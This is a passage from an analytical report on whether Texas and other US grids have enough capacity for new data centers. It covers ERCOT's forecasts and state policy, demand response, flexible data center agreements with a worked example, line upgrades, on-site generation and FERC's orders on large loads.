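ERCOT didn't need power from batteries at that hour. Joshua Rhodes, an energy researcher at the University of Texas, told S&P Global that batteries "were still, on net, charging" when demand peaked. Power cost less than $30 per megawatt-hour. *Texas Grid Predicts Record Demand as Heat Rises, Wind Power Sags* (Rosenthal and Hast, 2026) reported that ERCOT had more than 20 GW in reserve, which matches the difference between the 111.4 GW above and peak demand.

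The batteries were needed a few hours later, and their output reached a record 11,980 MW that day, according to Grid Status' *Another Record Bites the Dust*. When net demand peaked, gas supplied the most power, followed by batteries, coal and wind. Upward pressure on prices began only when the batteries' output started to fall. Wind usually picks up at night in Texas, as The Texas Tribune explains, but it may not during a heat wave. In August, forecasters expected wind output to drop by as much as 5 GW just as demand rose.

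Doug Lewin, who works on Texas energy markets for Google, argued that the summer showed how much solar had helped. Utility Dive (2026) quoted him comparing Texas with PJM. PJM declared an emergency when it neared its record, while Texas broke its old record seven times in July with "no emergencies, not even close". Google builds data centers and has an interest in the grid looking ready for more of them. Solar does help on hot afternoons, as Lewin says, but the risk in Texas has moved to other hours.

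### Why the evening and winter mornings are tight

ERCOT's summer forecast for 2026 has demand falling by 12.7 GW between the late-afternoon peak and 9 p.m. Solar output falls by more, from 29 GW to zero, because the sun has set by then. Other sources therefore have to supply about 16 GW more at 9 p.m. than at the peak.

Data centers will make this worse because they don't use less power in the evening. Demand at 9 p.m. is 86% of the daily peak in ERCOT's forecast for 2026 and 91% in its forecast for 2030. Between those years, evening demand grows by 44.8 GW, slightly more than peak demand does.

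In winter, Texas RE puts the highest risk in the hour ending at 8 a.m., when electric heating use is high, the sun is barely up and batteries may have run down overnight. Ascend finds that Texas batteries last long enough to cover part of the gap at sunset in summer but are less effective in longer emergencies.

In its outlook for July 2026, ERCOT put the chance of having to declare an energy emergency below 1% even in the riskiest hour, from 8 to 9 p.m. This is good evidence that the grid had some spare capacity that summer, but it doesn't cover winter or the growth expected in 2027 and 2028.

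### Ascend's argument that supply will limit demand

An Ascend study projects that more than 80% of the new large loads proposed for connection in Texas will lack matching generation by 2030, as Wilden (2026) reported for Utility Dive in *Texas Hits New Peak Demand Record, but Supply Constraints will Limit Growth*. Ascend sells market forecasts to power developers and investors.

Ascend starts with the roughly 450 GW of large loads in ERCOT's queue. It estimates that developers can finish about 40 GW of generation by 2030, given slow grid connections, long development times and the shortage of gas turbines. It forecasts peak demand of 120 GW in 2030, assuming that projects run late and that 55.4% of proposed loads succeed.

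The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds. 40 GW of generation would cover less than 10% of the 450 GW queue, so Ascend may have used a narrower list of loads for its headline figure. Either way, a lack of generation for a project does no harm if the project is never built. Officials think about 65 GW of large loads is most likely to open by 2032, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Ascend's 40 GW would cover about three fifths of that by 2030.

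What the 40 GW measures is also unclear. Modo Energy's *ERCOT Market Outlook Report* (2026) expects 41.5 GW of solar and batteries in 2026 and 2027 alone. If both firms count nameplate capacity over similar periods, developers would pass Ascend's total for 2030 before the end of 2027. Ascend may instead be counting how much new demand the generation can support, since it also writes that the plants in the queue could support under 40 GW of large loads.

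Ascend's more important argument is that demand can't exceed supply for long. ERCOT won't connect customers it can't serve, and companies won't build data centers without power. "If there's no supply to meet new load, then that new load won't materialize," Ascend's Brent Nelson told Latitude Media in *Is the Texas grid overestimating load growth?*. Some projects would move elsewhere, and the rest would use up new capacity as it arrives. Spare capacity would stay low, but that wouldn't necessarily cause blackouts.

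This reasoning is persuasive, and Ascend's forecast has held steady. In May 2025, Ascend Analytics (2025) expected almost the same 2030 peak, 119 GW, with supply outpacing demand through 2026 and scarcity starting in 2027. But the forecast can't reveal a large shortage because it limits demand based on supply. Charles River's method for PJM has the same weakness. Companies can also get around the supply limit by building their own power plants, and Ascend says more of them are considering this.

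### What the state has done

Texas has tried to control which large customers connect, to make them cut their use in emergencies and to get more gas plants built.

Senate Bill 6, which the governor signed in June 2025, requires customers that draw 75 MW or more to disclose details of their projects and accept limits on their power use during grid emergencies, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. ERCOT is still building the control system for imposing these limits. The first version was due to start in late June 2026 and covers only large loads that share a site with existing power plants. ERCOT planned to spend the rest of the year adding other customers' data and live readings of their demand.

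The law could greatly reduce the capacity Texas needs, depending on how many data centers can switch off. Nelson said ERCOT's modeling assumed about 85% of new load could cut its use at peak times, which he called "a little bit aggressive". If Ascend's forecast growth of 29 GW came entirely from large loads and 85% of that load could switch off, only 4 or 5 GW would need power during a shortage. If 50% could switch off, more than 14 GW would need power. An order to switch off protects households, but a data center still needs spare capacity on the grid to run without interruption.

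**Batch Zero** is ERCOT's first study of large loads as a group. Previously, ERCOT studied each request separately and often had to repeat the work when other projects changed. Under Batch Zero, mature projects that have finished their studies keep their full allocation. ERCOT then works out how much power the grid can reliably deliver to the next group and leaves the rest for a later batch. When the commission approved the process on 18 June 2026, ERCOT expected more than 100 GW to qualify for the first two groups. By August, officials thought it could be as much as 200 GW.

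ERCOT was due to sort the projects by 7 August, but on 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered it to verify every data center project before letting any advance. ERCOT announced in *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) that it was postponing the sorting. The audit covers each project's ownership and effect on the community, among other things, and ERCOT must refuse to connect any project that doesn't comply. The law firm Gibson Dunn stresses in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order does not ban building data centers.

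In September, ERCOT planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). About 300 projects are in the first group, and 90% of them are data centers (Inside Climate News, *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*). ERCOT aims to file its findings on 10 December 2026. When Utility Dive reported that plan, ERCOT had not set a new date for the Batch Zero results because it did not yet know how long the audit would delay the study.

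**The Texas Energy Fund** offers $10 billion in state loans for new gas plants at below-market rates. In February 2025, WBAP, a Texas radio station, reported that ERCOT had tested a scenario with 9,720 MW from the fund. Supply stayed sufficient, but only because ERCOT also assumed slower demand growth and no delays to the plants. With the 11% breakdown rate that Carden and colleagues used for gas, 9,720 MW would provide about 8.7 GW at peak, a little more than one year's growth in Ascend's forecast.

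The fund was still lending to gas projects in July 2026, when Ascend argued that cheap loans don't solve the underlying problem, which is that a plant's income is unpredictable. Ascend also suspects that the state has underestimated the risk that borrowers won't repay. The loans can help a developer who already has turbines on order, but they can't shorten the wait for developers who don't.

The Texas commission also approved a new reserve service on 9 July. It will pay plants that can run on demand to stand by for evenings when solar output fades or demand exceeds the forecast. This gives such plants some income outside the rare price spikes. Several generators and cooperatives voted against the design, and some wanted it to support long-term reliability as well as daily operations. ERCOT is also considering whether to make large customers bring their own new generation. That would match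 new demand with new supply, but Ascend warns that it would hurt existing plants whose owners were counting on scarcity.

### Whether ICF's claim holds in Texas

The best argument against ICF's claim is that developers build quickly in Texas. The state had almost 21.2 GW of batteries at the end of June 2026, up from less than 16.7 GW six months earlier and 1.3 GW at the end of 2021. Modo Energy expects new solar and batteries to keep supply ahead of demand through 2027. It also cut its forecast of the 2027 peak by 8 GW in one quarter, because the group study makes it harder for data centers to connect.

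Building quickly helps less with evening demand. Suppose half of Modo's 41.5 GW is solar and half is batteries. At Carden and colleagues' summer evening ratings, this capacity would provide about 7 GW if the batteries last two hours and 13 GW if they last four. ERCOT forecasts that demand at 9 p.m. will grow by 27 GW between 2026 and 2028. If the peak instead follows Ascend's path to 120 GW, demand will grow by about 14 GW in two years. So even a very fast buildout keeps up with evening demand only if demand grows more slowly than ERCOT expects and most new batteries last four hours. Some of the plants due in 2026 were already running that summer. Meeting demand on winter mornings would be even harder.

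Utility Dive reports ICF's claim as no spare capacity for growth after 2027, while ICF's release says there is none now. The Utility Dive version fits the evidence better for Texas, whereas the release's version fit better for PJM. The Texas grid met record demand with a low risk of shortages, and both ERCOT's December report and Modo's forecast show it tightening mainly after 2027. But measured against ERCOT's provisional 22% target, Texas had almost no surplus even in 2026, so ICF could defend the release's wording if it used a similar target.

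A company that wants to open a data center in early 2027 may therefore find that Texas has enough power for it on most days but that it can't yet get permission to connect. By 2028, a shortage of evening and winter capacity will probably be the bigger obstacle, unless many of the other data centers in the queue drop out.

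## Serving new demand before new plants are ready

A gas plant ordered in late 2026 will probably not run before 2030, so data centers and factories that open sooner need other sources of capacity. In ICF's June release, senior vice president Kyle Wiggins called for action on generation, transmission, "demand-side resources, and flexible operations". Utilities can pay customers to use less at peak times, connect data centers that agree to cut back, send more power through existing lines, upgrade old plants, or let customers generate their own power. Plant owners can also postpone closures, as some already have.

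ICF wrote in the same release that it runs hundreds of demand-side programs across North America, which is a good reason to check its advice against evidence from others.

A data center may have to wait for power because the region has too little generation at peak, or because it has enough generation but lacks the lines to deliver the electricity. Some quick measures help with only one of these problems.

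### Demand response and efficiency programs

A factory in a demand response program might stop a production line for three hours when the utility asks, in return for a yearly payment. A *virtual power plant* does the same with thousands of small devices, such as home batteries, thermostats and car chargers, which one company controls together.

These programs already provide 30 to 60 GW nationally, according to an Energy Department estimate in the Climate Leadership Council's *Why is so much grid capacity going unrealized?* (2026). The council, which promotes climate policy, puts the technical potential at 174 GW, the most the equipment could provide if every suitable customer signed up. The programs need no turbines or interconnection studies, so they can grow as fast as customers join.

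Demand response can cost little. Muthiah and Parmar, the two ICF executives, cite Public Service Company of Oklahoma, which bought it for $32 per kilowatt a year. They estimate that on-site generation at a data center costs more than $100. PJM's July auction price works out to about $119. But the Oklahoma figure comes from one program, and the cheapest customers usually join first, so the next few gigawatts would probably cost more.

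Demand response fails when customers don't cut as much as they promised. PJM can ask them to reduce their use in an emergency but can't switch them off. Still, PJM rates demand response at 90% for 2029/30, compared with 75% for combined-cycle gas.

Efficiency programs pay for equipment that uses less power all the time, such as better air conditioners and insulation. Customers don't have to respond to a request to cut their use, but the savings build up slowly, one building at a time. The savings help reliability most if they come in the hours when power shortages are most likely. Insulation in an electrically heated home helps a lot on a winter morning, for example, when a better air conditioner saves nothing. *Early Examples Show Efficiency and Demand Flexibility in Buildings Can Help*, from the advocacy group ACEEE, presents efficiency and load shifting as part of the solution for data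 center demand, which seems a fair description of their scale.

### Data centers that cut their use for a few hours

Utilities build a grid to meet the few hours of highest demand, so it has unused capacity for most of the year. Demand on the invented grid peaks at 10 GW and averages 6 GW. A new customer that stays off during the peak hours could run on existing plants the rest of the time.

*Rethinking Load Growth*, published in 2025 by Duke University's Nicholas Institute, estimates that the US could add as much as 98 GW of large new loads if they gave up 0.5% of their yearly electricity, according to Energy Central's *In an era of rising rates, policies to strengthen power system flexibility*. That cut equals shutting down completely for 44 hours a year, or running at half power for 88. The 98 GW is slightly more than all the data center growth that US planners expect by 2030.

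That figure is an upper limit. It adds up the room for new demand on many regional grids, but data centers cluster in a few of them. It is also based on the assumption that existing plants can reliably meet the existing peak, which PJM's last two auctions cast doubt on. Reaching it would also require nearly every new data center to take part.

ICF's own model, which covers only PJM, also shows that the grid could serve much more demand, but its worst case is harsher. Muthiah and Parmar found that flexible data centers could let PJM serve 30 GW of new demand on top of the 13.5 GW it could serve without interruption. These data centers would cut back for about 80 hours a year on average. In extreme conditions, they would have to cut back for more than 300 to 400 hours, and local line problems could add more hours.

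PJM has planned for much less, forecasting a need for 5 GW of flexibility by 2030. Tyler Norris, who led the Duke study, called that forecast "fairly conservative" in Latitude Media's *PJM forecasts need for 5 GW of load flexibility by 2030*.

Field trials have only begun to test whether data centers can cut back as often as these models assume. DCFlex, a project of 53 utilities, grid operators and large cloud companies, has run pilots in Arizona, North Carolina and France. *Electricity Affordability and Load Growth* (Millican, Arent and Sandalow, 2026) reports that the Arizona data center reduced or shifted 10% to 40% of its computing during a simulated peak. The simulation showed that the software works, but it didn't test whether an owner would slow down paying customers' work on five cold mornings in a row.

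The think tank Ember is far less optimistic about shifting computing, and reports in *Data centre flexibility is drawing attention* that only 3% of the world's data center capacity could shift its demand. The Arizona result is probably higher because a pilot can choose computing jobs that are easy to delay. Ember sees more potential in on-site batteries and generators, which let a data center draw less from the grid while its computers keep running.

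This flexibility gets more expensive as more data centers use it. The first few on a grid have to cover only the steepest peaks, so they can use emergency diesel generators, which are cheap to buy but expensive to run. Evolved Energy Research found in its modeling that later data centers need more expensive generation to meet growing energy needs. A study of flexible connections in PJM argues that data centers could pay for these resources themselves and so protect other customers. But two of the companies involved in the study sell products for such connections, as one of their founders told Canary Media.

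SPP offers a conditional service under which a customer accepts power cuts until the grid can serve it fully. The main attraction for a data center is speed. Under SPP's original proposal, the customer would get a finished study in 90 days and uninterrupted service within five years, according to White & Case's *Grid operators propose innovative measures to manage electricity demand from data centers*. FERC approved the service in June 2026. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* points out that only a handful of grid operators have anything comparable.

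Firm commitments from data centers are also rare, according to E&E News' *New rules could make data centers grid assets*, though Google has agreed to 1 GW of demand response at its sites across the South and Midwest.

In a November 2025 report, PJM's independent market monitor modeled the effect of adding 20 GW of data centers. If all of them acted as demand response, other customers would pay an extra $396 million a year. If a tenth of them refused, the extra cost would be $5.48 billion, according to Latitude Media's *Is data center flexibility a regulatory fiction*. The increase is so large because 2 GW of inflexible demand would cause a shortage in the auction, which would raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

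### A 500 MW data center, worked through

Suppose a 500 MW data center wants to connect in a region that has no spare capacity and must keep capacity 15% above peak demand. The data center runs at full power all year, except for up to 50 hours when it agrees to cut its use by 40%.

The energy given up is small:

*200 MW × 50 hours = 10,000 MWh*

The data center would otherwise use 4.38 million MWh a year, so it loses 0.23% of its electricity. The capacity saved is much larger.

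| | No agreement | With the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand during a shortage (MW) | 500 | 300 |
| Accredited capacity needed, with the 15% reserve (MW) | 575 | 345 |

The agreement removes the need for 230 MW of accredited capacity. Supplying that capacity would take 256 MW of new gas plants or 2.3 GW of solar at the invented grid's ratings. The gas plants would cost about $610 million at the $2,400 per kilowatt that Rabobank reports.

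At PJM's July price, 230 MW of capacity costs $27 million a year, or about $2,700 for each of the 10,000 MWh the data center gives up. An owner who values a megawatt-hour of computing at less than that gains from the deal, provided the owner receives the saving. One federal energy regulator told E&E News that price signals "clearly are not enough" to produce this kind of investment.

But the region had no spare capacity to begin with, so it still needs the remaining 345 MW. To connect without new capacity on the grid, the data center would have to cut its power use to zero during shortages or cover the other 300 MW with its own batteries and generators.

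Now suppose a severe winter brings 80 hours of shortage, the average in ICF's model. After hour 50, the data center has met its obligation and goes back to 500 MW. For the other 30 hours, the grid operator has to supply 200 MW that planners had left out, or 6,000 MWh. With 350 hours of shortage, the gap is 60,000 MWh, six times what the data center gave up. The operator would have to use its reserves, import power or cut off other customers.

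| Hours of shortage in the year | Covered by the agreement (MWh) | Not covered (MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 350 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

The grid can manage one data center returning to full power, but fifty with the same contract would add 10 GW of demand, possibly within the same cold spell. Gas plants also tend to fail together in a freeze.

This is why the limit on hours is contentious. Muthiah and Parmar report that data center companies want caps so they can estimate their losses, while utilities and consumer groups object that caps move the risk to homes and small businesses. Caps have both effects, so planners should credit a capped agreement with less than its full 200 MW, just as they already give less than full credit to a battery that runs out after four hours.

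### More power through existing lines

*Grid-enhancing technologies* are equipment and software that let existing transmission lines carry more power. The best known is the dynamic line rating. A line heats up as it carries current and sags if it gets too hot, so its owner limits the current. Many owners use a fixed limit based on cautious assumptions about the weather. With a dynamic rating, the owner uses sensors and forecasts to raise the limit when wind or cold air cools the line.

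In deployments across three states in 2021, dynamic ratings averaged 9% to 33% above fixed ratings in winter and 26% to 36% above in summer, according to slides by Selker (2026). Millican and colleagues report that at the Pennsylvania utility PPL, dynamic ratings cut congestion by up to 65% on monitored lines and saved more than $50 million.

Other equipment steers power from crowded lines onto emptier ones, which freed 2 GW of capacity on the British grid. *Advanced conductors*, some with carbon fiber cores instead of steel, can nearly double what a line carries without new towers. Installation takes months, while an average new transmission project takes a decade. Planners could use these tools to relieve bottlenecks within 12 months, according to *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026), a presentation by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), whose members work on grid planning.

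None of this generates electricity, so if PJM as a whole is short of accredited capacity, better lines inside PJM won't fix that. They could help where import limits are the problem, as in PJM's Virginia and Chicago areas, or where a finished plant can't deliver its full output. The council's estimate of 522 GW of unused grid capacity is therefore not comparable with ICF's 445 GW of new plants. The estimate's largest category is grid-enhancing technologies, part of the data comes from trade associations, and the council warns that the categories overlap.

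Dynamic ratings also depend on the weather. In the three-state deployments, they exceeded the fixed rating more than 85% of the time. But hot evenings are among the worst times for cooling a line and the most likely times for a shortage, so the average gain probably overstates how much dynamic ratings help during a shortage.

Interim upgrades can also make it harder for regulators to justify larger transmission lines later. Brattle's *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026) describes how an interim upgrade, once it is running, reduces the remaining benefit of a larger line. The region then ends up with a patchwork of small fixes at a higher total cost.

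### Upgrades to existing plants

An existing plant has land, permits and a grid connection, so its owner can often add capacity sooner than a developer building a new plant. At a nuclear plant, an *uprate* raises the reactor's permitted output, usually with better turbines and other equipment. New turbine parts can raise a gas plant's output. An owner can also add batteries and send their power through the plant's grid connection when it has spare capacity.

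Constellation, the largest US nuclear operator, is pursuing uprates and offers contracts that pair its existing plants with new batteries, generation and demand response, according to Utility Dive's *Load Management, Efficiency & Demand Response*. The Climate Leadership Council estimates that extra capacity at existing plants has less national potential than either grid-enhancing technologies or demand response.

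Upgrades have added little capacity so far. In PJM's July auction, upgrades and new plants together added only 525 MW, even though the price hit the cap. Costs vary too much from plant to plant for one national figure to be useful. Each plant can take only a limited amount of extra equipment, and large turbine parts come from the same busy manufacturers as new turbines. A battery that shares a plant's grid connection adds nothing in hours when the plant is already using the full connection. Upgrades are worth doing first where they are available, but they can't meet much of the demand from a data center boom.

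### Power plants on the customer's site

A data center can also build its own power plant *behind the meter*, so that its power never passes through the public grid, or it can locate beside a plant that also sells to the grid. Most developers who do this choose gas. Solar and wind need more land and can't run on demand.

The amounts could be large, since projects with on-site generation make up about a third of planned data center capacity in the Wood Mackenzie count cited earlier. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) describes developers building gas plants because grid connection delays are holding up very profitable projects. Muthiah and Parmar's figure of more than $100 per kilowatt a year is about three times what the Oklahoma utility paid for demand response, but the extra cost may matter little to a company that can open a year earlier.

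On-site plants wait as long for large turbines as plants on the grid do, though smaller engines arrive sooner. Every turbine that goes to a data center is unavailable to a utility. A site with no grid connection also needs spare generators in case one breaks down, whereas a grid spreads that risk over hundreds of plants. Julia Hoos of Aurora told Latitude Media in late 2025 that a large load fully separate from the grid "just doesn't exist today".

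BloombergNEF also warns that building and running every gas plant announced for US data centers would add emissions equal to 10% of the power sector's 2025 total. Many of these plants are meant to be temporary, but once an owner has paid for one, keeping it running may be cheaper than switching to the grid.

The most useful version for reliability is a plant that matches the data center's demand and stays connected to the grid. This is the only approach that PJM's market monitor endorses as ready to use. But the new plant must start at the same time as the data center, which brings back the delay that the quick measures were supposed to avoid.

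### Whether these measures hold down prices

In June 2026, Millican and two colleagues at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy argued that demand response and grid-enhancing technologies could ease pressure on electricity prices. Their commentary draws on a price analysis by Berkeley Lab and Brattle, published examples, and roundtables with officials, companies and researchers in New York, Washington and Austin. They did no modeling of their own. Google's charitable arm supported the work.

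The problem they describe is well documented. The average household electricity price rose 6% in 2025, or 2.6% after inflation. Investor-owned utilities asked regulators for $18 billion in rate increases, the most since the mid-1980s. Equipment is also much more expensive, with transformer prices up 89% since 2019.

They also found that growing demand doesn't always raise prices. In the states where demand grew fastest from 2019 to 2025, average prices generally fell by more than one cent per kilowatt-hour after inflation, because the grid's fixed costs were spread over more sales. Nebraska, New Mexico and North Dakota added large customers while their real prices fell. A measure that lets a region serve new customers without building as much should therefore help lower other customers' bills.

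There is less evidence on how much it would help. The commentary's largest figure is $180 billion in savings by 2050, which it credits to grid-enhancing technologies in general. But the underlying study is about advanced conductors, as Utility Dive correctly reported, so the figure doesn't measure savings from line ratings or demand response. The commentary also doesn't estimate the effect on an average bill.

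A 2026 Duke study found that cutting data centers' peak demand by 1% to 2% could lower electricity rates by 0.5% to 2.8%, according to Construction Dive (2026). That would save a household paying $150 a month between 75 cents and $4.20 a month. But Muthiah and Parmar point out that flexible data centers still use power the rest of the time, so less efficient plants run more often and wholesale prices rise.

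Millican and colleagues say regulation discourages utilities from using more of these cheap measures. Utilities typically earn a return of 9% to 10% on what they invest, so a $500 million line is more profitable for them than a $10 million set of sensors that does part of the same job. The Climate Leadership Council gives the same reason, and adds that 15 years of flat demand made the savings look unimportant.

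### FERC's rule on connecting large loads

The US has no national rule yet on how data centers connect to the grid. The Trump administration wanted one, and an early proposal would have made large customers pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they cause. The proposal drew more than 3,500 pages of comments, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026).

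On 18 June 2026, FERC took a narrower route, ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for large loads. ERCOT is outside that jurisdiction. In *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, Sorg and Paullin (2026) say the orders are less than the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash".

The orders do not change any operator's rules or prescribe new ones, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026). FERC's *Speed to Power Solutions* (2026) lists what the commission hopes to see: studies that take 60 to 90 days, more use of flexible loads and grid-enhancing technologies, and contracts that keep costs from shifting to other customers. The law firm McGuireWoods (2026) reports that the commission also left the national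 rulemaking open and warned that it could still act.

Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators had filed reforms by 19 November. PJM proposed its joint review of plants and large loads. Howland reports that others focused on flexible loads, customers who bring their own capacity, and making costs clearer.

A company planning a data center for 2028 can't rely on any of these proposals until FERC accepts them. FERC may not, since it had rejected most of PJM's curtailment plan a month earlier.

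### The dispute over the quick measures

In autumn 2026, analysts complained that regional plans were neglecting fast, low-cost ways to make room for large loads. Trabish (2026) reports in *Power system plans to meet large-load demand miss near-term solutions* that most of the planners' work on quick measures went into flexible access to existing lines. The critics wanted more work on advanced transmission technologies. Larson (2026) argues more broadly in *The Fastest New Capacity Is the Grid You Already Have* that both approaches could free idle capacity sooner than new lines could be built.

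Planners have good reason to be cautious, because other customers may lose power if they count on a cut in demand that doesn't happen. ESIG wants planners to use quick measures, but still advises them to count flexible load only if it is clearly defined, visible to the operator, and controllable or enforceable, which would rule out a data center's promise to help when it can.

PJM's demand response programs mostly combine smaller customers, and PJM can't send live instructions to a single large data center at a specific point on the grid. ERCOT can, and it can also check whether the customer complied and penalize it if it didn't. Senate Bill 6 expands ERCOT's emergency powers. NERC cut ERCOT's expected summer 2026 demand by 3.7 GW, or 4.6%, partly because ERCOT can curtail more data centers in an emergency, according to Developments Today's *Flexible demand is becoming a grid resource* (2026).

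Doubts about whether flexibility is dependable are mostly about contracts and controls, which regulators can fix faster than a turbine shortage. A Duke policy brief, *Leveraging Large Load Flexibility to Facilitate Access to Power While Protecting Customers*, recommends that states define a separate class of flexible large loads for customers who commit to cut their use when directed.

The critics are right that line upgrades deserve more attention where delivery is the bottleneck, but their argument is weaker if they present upgrades as a solution to PJM's capacity shortfall.

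### Testing ICF's recommendation

Independent evidence supports the direction of ICF's advice. The Duke researchers, who don't run utility programs, also found that brief cuts could make room for a lot of new demand, and PJM gives demand response one of its highest ratings. But ICF is more optimistic than Duke. Its 30 GW is for PJM alone, which has about a fifth of the country's peak demand, while Duke's 98 GW is for the whole country. Still, Muthiah and Parmar published the risk of 300 to 400 hours of cuts, even though it makes the idea harder to sell.

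Their article is less neutral about who should provide the flexibility. They suggest that utilities expand existing demand response programs and that data centers help pay for them, and ICF is paid to run such programs. The Oklahoma price supports that suggestion, but a single program is weak evidence for a national policy.

How much these measures could add by 2030 depends on how many customers sign firm agreements. The table gives a cautious guess, based on the 50 GW of new data centers that E&E News reports as the upper end of expectations for 2030 and the Energy Department's estimate of existing demand response. The assumptions about growth and participation are mine.

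| Measure | Assumption | Capacity saved or added by 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible data centers | Half of 50 GW agrees to cut 25%, with a 15% reserve saved as well | 7 |
| Demand response and virtual power plants | Existing programs grow by a tenth | 3 to 6 |
| Grid-enhancing technologies | They move power but don't generate it | 0 |
| Plant upgrades and on-site generation | No reliable national figure | – |
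| Total | | 10 to 13 |

If developers keep adding 76 GW a year after 2027, instead of speeding up as ICF expects, the country would be about 11 GW short of its requirement in 2030. Quick measures on this scale would roughly close that gap, unless ICF has already counted some of them in its forecast. If only 3% of the new data center capacity could cut its use, in line with Ember's estimate for shifting computing, the figure in the first row would fall from 7 GW to less than 2 GW.

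The gigawatts also have to be in the right place. PJM has about 35% of the country's data center demand, so its share of the 7 GW would be around 2.5 GW. That would cover PJM's 2028/29 shortfall if it falls to 630 MW, which Jefferies considers possible, but only about a third of it if the July figure of 6.8 GW is right.
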